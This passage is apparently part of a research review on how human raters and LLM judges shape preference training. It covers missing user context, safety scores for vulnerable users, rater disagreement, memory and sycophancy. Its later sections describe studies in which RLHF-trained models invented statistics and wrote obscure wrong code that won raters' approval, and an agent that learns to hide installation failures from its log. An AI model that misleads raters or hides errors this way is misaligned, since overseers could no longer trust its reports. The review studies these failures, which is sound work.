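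Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used more qualified raters in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*. Sixteen experts, all with at least a master's degree, compared long research reports. At least three experts judged each pair, and a majority vote settled the label. The experts judged how well each report met the need expressed in the question, but the questions didn't come from people who had those needs. A program drew chains of linked facts from a database, a language model turned them into more than 5,000 questions, and GPT-5 reworded these to sound like real users.

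### Language models as raters

An LLM judge costs much less than sixteen experts and reads each answer to the end, but its criteria for a good answer often come from human labels. Lv and colleagues used their experts' choices to train a model that writes a rubric for each new question. A judge then scores two reports with the rubric, which earns +1 if the experts' preferred report gets the higher score and −1 if it doesn't. Smaller parts of the reward cover the rubric's format and another model's rating of its quality. Training therefore favors criteria that reproduce the experts' choices. If all the experts overlooked something, the model can't learn from their labels to include it in a rubric. The researchers had also removed reports with evident factual errors before the experts saw them, so the experts' choices contain little information about how to catch such errors.

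Other developers tell a model whose perspective to take. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) prompts a model to compare answers as a technical specialist, a safety advocate, an empathetic communicator or an "everyday user", and gives the everyday user's judgment four times the weight. These prompts don't supply details such as the tenant's lease, and the model's idea of an everyday user comes from whatever it learned in training.

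Researchers also use human labels to test automatic judges. Bhattacharjee and colleagues checked their automatic grader of sycophancy against labels from three of the paper's authors, and it matched the majority on 275 of 299 replies, or 92%. This is good evidence that the grader applies the authors' definition, as intended. A high match is harder to interpret for a judge of general quality. Where two raters agree 73% of the time, a judge that always picked the reply most raters prefer could match a randomly chosen rater about 84% of the time. It would agree with raters more often than they agree with each other, even if it had no information about the requester. Bai and colleagues similarly found that their reward model agreed with the crowdworkers more often than the researchers did.

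There is very little evidence comparing LLM judges directly with requesters, and it is mixed. Numaya and colleagues had GPT-4o score how closely the system's style matched the user's. In the conversations on assigned topics, its scores correlated more strongly with the outsiders' overall preferences (0.47) than with the users' own (0.27). Li and colleagues found that language models identified authors' emotions better than human readers did on nearly every measure, though still with significant errors. Telling the models the author's demographic details improved their guesses only slightly.

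## What does a rater miss by not knowing the user's situation, and does supplying it help?

Most of the raters and LLM judges described so far give context-blind ratings, based only on the prompt and the answer. This is a particular problem for personal advice.

### One answer, several people

*Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a judge's verdict on advice about health and money changes once the judge has a description of the person asking. Language models turned the requests for advice in 2,700 Reddit posts on these topics into general questions without personal details, such as how to tell whether a house is too expensive. Two researchers chose six questions for each of eight themes, which ranged from debt to caring for a parent. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered them.

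The team then recruited people with a postgraduate degree who reported professional experience in healthcare or financial advice, and asked them to invent clients of low, medium and high vulnerability. Each profile covered 14 facts, including income, debts, family, health and skill with technology. A highly vulnerable client had several problems at once, such as debt, illness and a lack of support. The team kept three profiles at each level for each theme.

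OpenAI's o3 model scored the answers for safety from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), first without a profile and then with each client's profile. Each time, it had to estimate how likely harm was, how bad it could be, and how well the answer guarded against it.

| Advice | No profile | Low vulnerability | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance, GPT-5 | 5.04 | 5.76 | 4.90 | 3.22 |
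| Finance, Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.62 | 5.36 | 4.36 | 2.86 |
| Finance, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.91 | 5.60 | 4.65 | 3.04 |
| Health, GPT-5 | 5.08 | 5.36 | 4.54 | 3.03 |
| Health, Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.98 | 5.12 | 4.01 | 2.82 |
| Health, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.06 | 5.33 | 4.18 | 2.88 |

Safety scores for identical answers fell from about 5 ("safe") to about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for the most vulnerable clients, but rose slightly for clients with few problems.

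One of the invented clients, Aisha, is 17 and has recently regained weight after anorexia. The question was how to lose weight without a gym or an expensive diet plan. The answer recommended eating a bit less, weighing yourself once or twice a week, and measuring your waist every two weeks. That is ordinary advice for most people, and the judge gave it a 5 without seeing a profile. For someone recovering from anorexia, this sort of tracking can trigger a relapse. The answer advised people with a history of disordered eating to check with a professional, but only in its last line.

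The other published case is weaker. James, a delivery driver with two children, earns $18,000 a year, owes $3,500 on credit cards, and wants to know what to do with a small inheritance. Kempermann and colleagues fault the answer for suggesting that he put the full amount in savings while he decides, since his debt costs far more than savings would earn. But the answer's next step was to pay off any debt charging more than about 7 or 8%. The harm to him is probably a delay in paying off the cards, plus a lot of reading about Treasury bills and retirement accounts.

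The size of the two-point drop depends heavily on the judge. Nobody formally checked o3's scores against those of doctors or financial advisers, which Kempermann and colleagues acknowledge as a fundamental limitation. The instructions that came with the profiles also let the judge score responses to highly vulnerable users one point lower than its other rules implied, so that instruction alone could account for about half the drop. The team takes the similar results across three models and two domains as a sign that the judge is reliable, but the same judge scored all six combinations with the same instructions, so any bias it has would appear in all of them. The direction of the effect is easier to believe, because Aisha's case is persuasive regardless of o3's score, and a rater who can't see her profile has no way to find the problem.

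### Would users supply the missing facts themselves?

People often mention their circumstances when they ask for advice, so questions without that context may exaggerate what raters miss. In a second study, Kempermann and colleagues added one, three or five facts from a client's profile to each question, collected new answers, and had o3 score them with and without the full profile. They chose the facts using two rankings. For each theme, 100 regular users of language models ranked the 14 facts by how likely they would be to mention them, and ten professionals ranked the same facts by how much they mattered for safe advice. The two top-five lists shared an average of 4.5 facts on health themes and 3.75 on finance.

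With five facts in the question, scores for highly vulnerable users rose from about 3 to almost 4, but a gap of roughly one point remained between the judge with the full profile and the judge without it. Whether the facts came from the users' list or the professionals' made no significant difference. The paper understates the effect of disclosure by calling it minimal. With the professionals' top five facts in the question, the gap for highly vulnerable users in finance shrank by 49% to 62%, depending on the model. In health, it shrank by a little over a third for Claude and Gemini.

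The users also only predicted what they would disclose. Healthy adults' survey answers about whether they would mention their health are poor evidence of what a teenager with an eating disorder would type when she wants a diet plan. It is also not always clear which facts an assistant should ask for. On a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement), the professionals' rankings scored 0.84 for debt management but only 0.15 for drinking and other risky habits.

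### Does context change which answer wins?

Preference training mostly uses comparisons rather than safety scores. *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether context changes which of two answers wins. The team took 3,580 queries from five collections used to test language models. GPT-4o classed 76% of them as open-ended and 18% as missing essential information. Three models all classed the same 1,881 queries as needing more context, which the team generated as follow-up questions and answers, about nine per query. For "Is coffee good for you?", a follow-up might ask whether the user has high blood pressure, with the answer yes. This context is invented, so it describes a possible user rather than the person who asked.

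The team compared three arrangements: nobody had the context, only the judge had it, or both the judge and the models writing the answers had it. Human raters and LLM judges compared answers from three pairs of models. The results for GPT-4o against Gemini 1.5 Flash were as follows, with ties making up the rest.

| Who had the context | Human raters: GPT-4o wins / Gemini wins | LLM judges: GPT-4o wins / Gemini wins |
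|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 40% / 49% | 39% / 53% |
| The judge only | 41% / 51% | 54% / 46% |
| The judge and the answering models | 53% / 33% | 68% / 32% |

When only the human raters had the context, the leading model stayed the same in all three pairs. The lead changed in two pairs once the models could also use the context in their answers. This second comparison tests which model adapts better to a described user, so it doesn't show that raters without the context had picked the wrong answers. Gemini's original lead over GPT-4o was also only 40 wins to 33, which could easily be chance. Context had a much larger effect on the LLM judges' rankings. Giving it to the judge alone reversed all three, although one pair had started almost level.

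Context also raised agreement between judges, by about 3 to 9 percentage points among people and 3 to 11 among LLM judges. All the increases among LLM judges were statistically significant, but only one of the six among people was. Malaviya and colleagues measured agreement as the share of votes that matched the most common vote on each example. On that measure, three people choosing at random would score between 63% and 75%, depending on how often they used the "tie" option. The human raters scored 66–71% without context and 71–76% with it, so those without context may have agreed hardly more than they would by chance.

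Some of the increase in agreement among human raters may come from using a checklist rather than from knowing more about the user. Raters with context first had to check whether each answer met each stated requirement, and that step alone would probably make their judgments more similar. The checklist may also explain why judges with context relied less on style, length and tone. By GPT-4o's classification, the share of their written explanations that rested on these surface features fell by 5 to 7 points.

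Malaviya and colleagues also looked at which users a model's answers suit when it is given no context. Gemini 1.5 Pro rated GPT-4o's default answers as more relevant to people from Western cultures, people with middle to high incomes, and young and middle-aged adults. Its ratings correlated reasonably well with human ratings for age (0.65) and culture (0.53), but poorly for income (0.28). If the pattern is real, answers given without context fail some groups of users more often than others.

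### Why raters disagree

Missing context can be hard to spot because it doesn't always make raters disagree. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined two datasets in which several people judged each pair of answers. They found disagreement about the better answer in 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. These figures leave out pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference.

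Three of the researchers read samples of the disputed pairs and labeled the causes, allowing more than one per pair. Length and detail were the most common cause, contributing to 38% of disputes in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Formatting contributed to 20% and 32%, and unclear requests to 20% and 22%. Raters also disagreed about how technical an answer should be in 10% of disputes in each dataset. Errors in an answer contributed to only 14% and 24%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual raters' preferences, whereas standard training treats it as noise to average away. The samples were small, and the researchers agreed only moderately with each other about the causes.

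Given these results, a description of the requester would help raters with unclear requests and with the technical level. It would help with length only if it covered how much the person likes to read. Otherwise, raters would still judge length by their own tastes.

Disagreement among raters also reveals a missing fact only when they make different assumptions about it. If every rater pictures a healthy adult, they will all approve of the diet plan, and the dataset will record a clear preference. A developer who checks only disputed pairs will then miss Aisha's case.

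Even when the data records a disagreement between raters, the reward model's scores may not reflect it. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on HelpSteer2 to predict raters' scores out of five. Its scores for two answers differed by an average of 1.57 points when the raters agreed on which was better, and by 0.86 when most of them called it a tie. When the raters were sharply split, with strong preferences on both sides, the average difference was 1.34, closer to the figure for agreement than to the figure for a tie.

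### What happens to the minority

Suppose someone asks for a plan to get fit in six weeks. Answer A is a demanding running program, and answer B suggests a check-up and some short walks. The prompt doesn't mention age or health, so each rater has to imagine the user. Eighty percent of the raters picture a healthy user, for whom A is worth 1, and 20% picture a frail one, for whom A is worth −10. B is worth 0 to either user.

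If each rater picks the better answer for the person they have in mind, A wins 80% of the votes. Its average value is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−10) = −1.2, so B is better on average. A reward model fitted to these votes still scores A higher than B by the natural logarithm of 0.8/0.2, or about 1.4. The votes and scores would be the same even if the running program were certain to kill the frail user and A were worth −1,000 to them.

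When raters make random mistakes, the votes reflect a little of how bad A is for a frail user, but not enough to make A lose. Under the Boltzmann model of choice with β at 1, raters who picture a healthy user pick A 73% of the time and raters who picture a frail one almost never do, so A still gets 58% of the votes.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls anything that affects the labels but is missing from the reward model's input "hidden context". It shows that a reward model trained on pooled labels affected by hidden context ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting method in which each voter ranks all the candidates and gives each one a point for every rival ranked below it.

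The reason lies in how the Bradley–Terry model fits its scores. Suppose that the data compares every pair of answers equally often. At the best fit, each answer i then satisfies

Σⱼ P(i beats j) = Σⱼ 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(i) − r(j))))

where both sums run over all the other answers j. The left side adds up the share of raters who prefer i to each rival, which is its Borda count divided by the number of raters. The right side is what the model predicts for that total, and it grows as r(i) grows. An answer with a higher Borda count must therefore have a higher score.

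The Borda count is a majority vote when there are only two answers, but with more, the winner can depend on which other answers are in the data. If we add four slightly worse versions of B to the fitness example, all raters put them below B, but those who picture a frail user still put them above A. For every 100 raters, A gets 80 points against each of its five rivals, or 400. B gets 20 points against A and 100 against each of the four copies, or 420. B now has the higher score, although no rater has changed their preference between A and B.

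The example also shows that informing the raters isn't enough if the reward model's input is only the prompt and the answer. Suppose a company gives every rater the real requester's medical history, and 80% of requesters are healthy. The raters no longer have to guess, but their votes still split 80 to 20, so the reward model learns the same preference for A as before.

### Adding the situation to the reward model

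A context-aware reward model scores an answer y to a prompt x in a stated context c, so r(x, y) becomes r(x, c, y). In the fitness example, it could score A higher for healthy users and B higher for frail ones. An assistant that also had the context could give each user the right answer, for an average value of 0.8, compared with −1.2 if everyone got A and 0 if everyone got B. Pitis and colleagues trained such a model, and on their test sets it judged context-specific preferences more accurately than GPT-4.

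The choice is harder for an assistant that lacks the context and must give everyone the same answer. It should choose B, but only because the harm to frail users is so large, and raters' choices between two answers are a poor measure of large harms. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 10 means that about one rater in 22,000 picks the worse answer. No realistic dataset could distinguish that from a gap of 8 or 12. Raters would instead have to score how bad an answer is for a given person, as o3 did for Kempermann and colleagues.

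Another approach needs no information about the requester. Siththaranjan and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both propose reward models that predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. Zhang and colleagues' version was clearly better than standard reward models at telling disputed pairs from undisputed ones. A developer could then train the assistant to avoid answers that a sizeable minority would rate very badly, which would favor B. However, the healthy majority would lose the running program, and the method can't protect someone like Aisha if no rater thinks of her.

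### Does remembering the user help?

Many assistants now store facts from earlier conversations and add them to new prompts, which could supply the missing context without asking the user to repeat it. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, the study that had people judge answers to their own ChatGPT queries, tested whether they prefer answers written with these memories. For each query, a model wrote one answer with the participant's stored memories and one without. The 87 participants chose the answer with memories 39% of the time and the one without 42% of the time, and otherwise rated the two about the same. When the instructions encouraged the model to use memories wherever possible, participants preferred the answer without them by 49% to 35%.

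With ordinary instructions, participants preferred GPT-5.2's and Claude Opus 5's answers with memories, but strongly preferred Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers without them. The researchers picked pairs in which memory made a large difference, so the figures don't describe typical use.

Automatic judges favored the use of memory far more than the users did. On pairs where participants had a clear preference, they chose the answer with memories 45% of the time. GPT-5.2, judging with the same memories in view, chose it 67% of the time, and an off-the-shelf reward model chose it 81% of the time. An assistant trained against either judge would probably learn to bring up personal details more often than people want.

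The researchers then built their own reward model. An LLM scored each pair of answers on about a dozen features, such as length, number of headings, and whether the memories justified personal assumptions. A simple statistical model learned from participants' choices how much weight to give each feature. It predicted new participants' choices 72.8% of the time, compared with 58.1% for GPT-5.2 as judge and 55.0% for always guessing that they chose the answer without memories. But it gave the most weight to headings and length. A version without memory features reached 67.0%, so those features added about 6 points. The model predicts which answer people like rather than which one serves them, and nobody has yet used it to train an assistant.

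A true fact about a user can be the wrong one to act on. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) contains 1,227 pairs of situations. Both situations in a pair have the same request and stored preference, but the preference should guide the answer in only one. Eight recent models answered both situations appropriately in only 3.6% to 18.3% of the pairs. Usually, they followed the preference both times. A stricter instruction about when preferences apply raised GPT-6 Astra's success rate from 17.9% to 26.8%.

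The grading behind those rates may be too harsh. In one case, a user who drinks only hand-poured, single-origin coffee is at a market with just enough credit for the self-service urn. Claude Opus 5 told him to skip the urn and get coffee later at another shop. The grader, itself a language model, counted this as a failure, but a real coffee enthusiast might well have agreed with the advice. Lu and colleagues also excluded answers that covered both possibilities, such as one drink if the user is alone and another in company, which a user might find helpful. Still, participants in the memory study disliked the same tendency to overuse what the model has stored.

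### Knowing the user and agreeing with the user

A profile can also make an assistant more sycophantic. In October 2026, Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta tested 14 models on 3,298 messages that each contained a claim and invited agreement. They measured how often a model failed to challenge a claim that needed correcting. Putting a one-paragraph profile of the matching user directly before the message raised that rate by 6.97 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

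The control conditions help explain the rise. A profile of a different person changed the rate very little, so extra text about some user isn't enough to produce it. A long conversation about science, mathematics and coding lowered the rate by 1.45 points. Earlier conversation with personal content raised it by 1.7 to 2.6 points, even when it came from another user. When about 32,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) of science and coding conversation came between the profile and the message, the total increase over no personalization was only 2.4 points. The increase was nearly the same for medium-stakes and high-stakes claims.

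These figures don't measure how often real assistants flatter users they remember. The users were synthetic, and the researchers tailored each message to its user to draw agreement, so the profile and message matched unusually well. Bhattacharjee and colleagues call the study a stress test. They also tested how models answer users and didn't train any model on ratings made with profiles. A judge that reads the same profile might also favor agreement, but that is untested.

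The result is compatible with Kempermann and colleagues' second study, in which facts about the user made the advice safer. A debt or an illness changes what good advice is, whereas a person's background and interests can suggest what they would like to hear, and one paragraph about a user may contain both kinds of fact. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest summarizing profiles differently, or leaving them out when a task calls for correction. Leaving them out entirely would be a mistake for someone like Aisha, whose medical history is the reason to correct the plan. A developer would have to select the facts relevant to the question, and the results from *PairPref* suggest that current models aren't good at this.

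### The price in privacy

The facts that would have changed the advice to Aisha are a teenager's psychiatric history and her family's finances. A company would have to show these to a stranger for a hired rater to take them into account. Using an LLM judge avoids that, but the company still has to collect and store them. Her profile also includes her mother's credit card debt, which her mother never agreed to share.

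Research on personal context avoids the most sensitive facts to protect participants. The participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* could edit their profiles, and the researchers told them to leave out sensitive information. As a result, the study tested memory mostly without the kind of fact that made the diet plan dangerous. The paper also warns that predicting someone would like a personalized answer isn't the same as having their consent to collect or keep their data.

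Invented profiles are enough to test whether an assistant's usual advice is dangerous for certain kinds of people, and they don't expose anyone's private information. But the assistant still won't know which kind of person is asking. It can ask, for example, whether the user has ever had an eating disorder, or put the warning before the diet plan instead of after it. The user then decides what to reveal, and the company need not keep the answer. But current evaluation methods can discourage asking. Zhang and colleagues found that LLM judges tend to pick a winner even when people are split, and that they unduly penalize models for asking the user to clarify an unclear request.

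## Why do convincing but wrong answers win comparisons?

Raters who can't check an answer, for example because they don't know tenancy law, have to judge it by signs of quality such as an assured tone or a tidy list of steps. People choose mechanics in much the same way, and it works fairly well as long as those signs accompany actual quality.

Suppose a rater compares a correct, hedged answer with a wrong, confident one. With probability d, she spots the error and picks the correct answer. Otherwise, she picks the confident answer 80% of the time, so the wrong answer wins with probability 0.8 × (1 − d). If she spots one error in five, it wins 64% of the time, and a reward model fitted to such choices scores it about 0.6 higher than the correct answer. The wrong answer wins most comparisons unless she spots at least 37.5% of errors.

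Training on these choices also makes an assured tone a less reliable sign that an answer is right. Suppose 50 answers sound assured and 50 sound hesitant, and that 35 of the assured ones and 25 of the hesitant ones are right. A rater who approves only assured answers approves 15 wrong ones. If the policy then learns to sound assured every time without becoming more accurate, she approves all 100 answers, including 40 wrong ones, and can no longer use tone to judge which are more likely to be right.

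### Which signs count

In practice, raters may spot far fewer than one in five errors. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. They used hidden instructions to ask the models to sound authoritative or uncertain, or to use complex or simple language. One group of crowdworkers marked errors in the answers, and another rated their overall quality out of five. The researchers then checked 300 of the answers themselves.

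| Hidden instruction | Answers with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Sound authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Use simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Use complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Even if all their marks were correct, the crowdworkers caught only about 9% of the faulty answers that sounded authoritative. They caught about 20% when the model had no special instruction, and up to 57% when it sounded uncertain. These percentages are rough because the crowdworkers judged more answers than the researchers did.

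The researchers checked only about 60 answers per style, so the styles may not really differ in how many errors they contain. They were also testing their own hypothesis, which may have biased their judgments. But the gap between the two columns for authoritative answers is far too large to be chance. The crowdworkers' working conditions help explain it. Hosking and colleagues told them to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but paid £0.60 for checking two answers for seven kinds of error. Since median pay came to more than £13 an hour, a typical worker spent less than three minutes on each pair.

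Assertive answers also got higher overall ratings, with a correlation of 0.68. Raters may reward assertiveness, or better answers may sound more assertive. The hidden instructions help separate these explanations because they changed the tone deliberately. Answers written to sound authoritative scored slightly higher than ordinary ones, and those written to sound uncertain scored lowest. However, the instruction to sound uncertain also raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%. Some of the low scores therefore reflect annoyance at getting no answer, so this is weak evidence that raters punish honest doubt.

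In a separate experiment with 900 answers, Hosking and colleagues estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall rating. Refusing a reasonable request lowered ratings the most, and factual errors lowered them much less. A refusal is easier to notice than a false date. First impressions also affected how crowdworkers marked errors. When the researchers swapped in an answer written for a different prompt, crowdworkers marked it as less factual, even though the swap didn't change whether its claims were true.

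The crowdworkers also preferred longer answers, until the text began to repeat itself. Hosking and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Kabir and colleagues, in which people preferred ChatGPT's answers to programming questions over human ones 39% of the time, although 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors. Both teams attribute this preference partly to ChatGPT's wordy, chatty style.

Length still mattered to the raters in Zhang and colleagues' 2025 study and to the users in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026). A longer answer may be more complete, and some users want the detail. But de Langis and colleagues found that raters tend to skip words towards the end of a reply, so they may give credit for paragraphs they have barely read.

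There is less evidence that training on ratings makes models more assertive. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Command 52B when raters judged the two equally good. But the models differed in many other ways, and Cohere, which makes Command, had also tuned it on preference scores. Two of the three researchers worked at Cohere.

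### Does training teach models to mislead raters?

To isolate the effect of training, researchers have to collect people's judgments of a model's answers from before and after training. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) did this for two tasks with known right answers.

In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five raters, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right and could consult the passage. The passages average about 5,000 tokens, which would take about 15 minutes to read. In the coding task, ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it on their own test cases. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the official tests for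 its problem, an average of 34. In both tasks, raters earned more for correct verdicts.

Wen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model for each task. For the reading task, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of arguments about similar passages and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. For the coding task, the reward depended on whether the program passed the two simplest official tests, to imitate raters in a pilot study, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

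| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval of all answers | Wrong answers approved, before and after training | Raters' error rate, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Coding, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

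Training hardly improved the accuracy of the models' answers, but raters approved wrong ones more often afterward, by about 24 percentage points in the reading task and 18 in the coding task. In the reading task, the raters' error rate rose from 42.9%, only a little better than guessing between two answers, to 58.5%, which is worse than guessing. The raters made no less effort after the models were trained, since they still used the full three minutes on reading and spent slightly longer on the programs.

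Before training, the reading model sometimes argued for one answer and then switched to the other, and raters noticed. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more believable. In one case, it made up economic statistics, and the rater cited them as a reason to agree.

After training, the coding model's wrong programs were harder to read, so raters relied more on their own tests, which these programs tended to pass. One such program passed every test its raters wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The corresponding program from before training passed 58.3% of the official tests, but its clear layout made the mistake easy to find.

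Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on whether their answers were correct. Accuracy improved, and approval of wrong answers rose much less. This suggests that the faulty reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused most of the effect.

### The critique

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead. But they dispute whether the original paper's experiment shows this happening under ordinary conditions, because they found serious problems in its code.

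In the reading task, the reward model received the question, the two possible answers and the policy's argument, but not the passage, according to an appendix to the original paper. It could therefore reward an argument for sounding right but had no way to check it.

The policy also lacked information, because the code cut each passage to its first few hundred tokens. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened passages still contained enough information to settle the questions. GPT-4o rated 88.6% of the training passages and 86.4% of the validation passages as insufficient. When they ran the original code, the trained policy gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. When the relevant text is missing, a policy can earn more reward by arguing more convincingly for a guess than by reading carefully.

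The cuts in the coding task were milder. About a third of the problem descriptions were missing their endings, and the policy's programs could be at most 384 tokens long. Chandna and colleagues suggest that this limit may have encouraged the dense style that raters found hard to read.

They then repeated the reading experiment with a general reward model. They gave the whole passage to both the policy and the reward model, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1 so that the passage would fit, and had the policy give its reasoning before its answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment.

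Another run makes this result harder to interpret. Chandna and colleagues kept the new model and prompts but again removed most of the text. Accuracy stayed near chance, as they expected, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. They had seen that decline with the original code and called it reward hacking. The full text therefore explains the large gain in accuracy, but the new model or prompts stopped the decline without it. The team didn't test which of the two was responsible.

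Their definition of reward hacking is also narrower than the original concern. A policy can win more approval while its accuracy stays the same, which is roughly what Wen and colleagues reported.

Chandna and colleagues re-ran only one of the three settings, partly because each run took eight high-end processors about three days. They didn't recruit human raters, so it is unknown whether the 28% of answers that were still wrong in their best run had become more convincing.

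### The reply, and what survives

In a reply published with the critique, Wen and colleagues defended the missing passage as part of the design. They wanted a reward model with the same weakness as real raters, who can't check a long article for every answer. Earlier experiments on supervising AI systems had also withheld the passage from the judges. They pointed out that they hadn't prompted or trained the policy to deceive, or explicitly rewarded deception. They also defended the shortened passages, saying that popular training software often cuts long inputs and that many companies lack the computing power to avoid it.

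This is a reasonable defense of a weak reward model, but the one they used was weaker than a hurried rater. Someone with three minutes can at least search the passage for a quotation, and the judges in the earlier experiments had help such as debates or a tool that verified quotations. The reply is less convincing about the policy, because raters' lack of time doesn't justify hiding most of the passage from the model that has to answer the question.

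The human results are still valid. People who had the passage and three minutes approved more wrong answers after training. The reading experiment shows what can happen when the reward model can't check an answer and the policy usually can't know the right one. Real assistants are sometimes in that position. For example, nobody can be sure how a particular court would read the tenant's lease, but users will ask anyway. The experiment doesn't show the same effect when a policy could earn approval by being right, and the re-run suggests that training might improve accuracy in that case.

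The coding result is less affected by the critique, because most of the problem descriptions were complete. But it comes from only ten raters, and its p-value of 0.049 is just under the usual threshold for statistical significance. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat that experiment with longer limits. Developers can also now run much fuller tests on code as part of the reward, which should catch many of the incorrect programs that these raters accepted. All these experiments used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which are far less capable than the leading assistants of 2026.

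### When raters see only part of what happened

Unlimited time doesn't help a rater who can't see the relevant facts. When an assistant searches the web or runs programs, much of its work is hidden from the rater, who may see only a log or a summary. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out mathematically what RLHF would teach a model when raters can't see everything it did.

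Let s be everything that happened, G(s) its true value to the rater, and O(s) the part she sees. From O(s), she forms a belief B about what might have happened, and she judges the result by its expected value under that belief:

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) · G(s′)

The sum runs over every possible course of events s′. Standard training on her choices then favors the policy with the highest average G_obs, which may not have the highest average G.

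The rater overestimates a result when G_obs is higher than G and underestimates it when G_obs is lower. Lang and colleagues compare the policy that looks best to her with the one that is actually best, and define two failures. In deceptive inflation, the first policy looks better to her and makes her overestimate its results more than the second does. In overjustification, the first policy makes her underestimate its results less, but its true value is lower.

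They prove that if the two policies really differ in quality, both by the rater's estimate and in truth, then the policy that looks best must show at least one of these faults. On average,

G_obs − G = overestimation − underestimation

Moving from the truly best policy to the best-looking one raises the average of G_obs and lowers the average of G, so the gap between the two averages grows. This can happen only if overestimation rises or underestimation falls. A rise in overestimation is deceptive inflation, since the policy also looks better, and a fall in underestimation is overjustification, since the policy's true value is lower.

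Lang and colleagues illustrate deceptive inflation with an agent that has to install graphics drivers and then a second piece of software. It can run the second installation with error messages switched off. If that installation fails, the log ends after the drivers, just as it would if the agent had never tried. Suppose not trying is worth 0 to the rater, a visible failure −5, and a hidden failure −6. Even if she thinks there is an 80% chance that a short log hides a failure, she values it at 0.8 × (−6) = −4.8, which is better than the −5 for a visible failure. The agent therefore learns to hide its errors unless she puts that chance above five-sixths, or about 83%.

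Their example of overjustification is a doctoral student who meets her adviser for an hour a week. She could summarize last week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest of the hour planning. If she instead goes through every detail, the adviser learns more about her work, but they have no time left to discuss what comes next.

Some of the preference for long answers may arise in the same way. A rater can't tell whether a two-line answer came from careful thought or a guess, so she may prefer one that lays out all its reasoning, even if the requester wanted two lines. None of the studies of length tested this conjecture.

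Making raters more suspicious isn't a reliable solution. If the second installation is very likely to fail, the agent should stop after installing the drivers. But the log from stopping looks the same as the log from a hidden failure, so a very suspicious rater marks it down. The agent then learns to attempt the installation with the error messages on, even though it expects to fail, because the rater scores a visible failure higher than a possible hidden one.

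Lang and colleagues also tested a training method that takes the rater's beliefs into account. They tried it with a simulated rater on four toy cases where standard training had failed. It found the best policy in three, although they attributed one of these successes to luck.

The method requires knowing what the rater believes, and even that may not be enough. In the first example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent turned off error messages. The rater may care about the difference, but we can't tell how much from her choices.

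The theorem doesn't estimate how large either problem would be in a real assistant. It assumes unlimited comparisons, a rater with fixed values, and training that finds exactly the policy she rates highest. It doesn't require any intention to deceive, since a policy can cause false beliefs simply because they earn reward. The theorem also applies to Direct Preference Optimization.

The theory also gives another way to interpret Wen and colleagues' results. If every answer is either right (1) or wrong (0) and the rater either approves it (1) or doesn't (0), the average overestimation is the share of answers that are wrong but approved. This share rose in their study. Their raters had the passage but not enough time to read it, so much of it was in effect hidden from them.

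### Persuasion and truth

Raters may find it harder to reject wrong answers as AI systems become more persuasive. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. It is therefore risky to assume that a rater will notice a well-argued mistake.

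Experiments on persuading people to donate don't show how often a rater would approve a convincing but wrong answer. Someone deciding whether to donate has a different task from a rater looking for errors, and people can also be persuaded of things that are true. A direct test would have the same system argue for answers known to be right and answers known to be wrong, with raters working under their usual time limits. If the system were equally convincing in both cases, the raters' choices wouldn't indicate which answers were true.

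## Do raters prefer answers that agree with the user?

A rater who picked answer A may have trusted its confident tone, but she may also have liked that it took the tenant's side.

### The standard account

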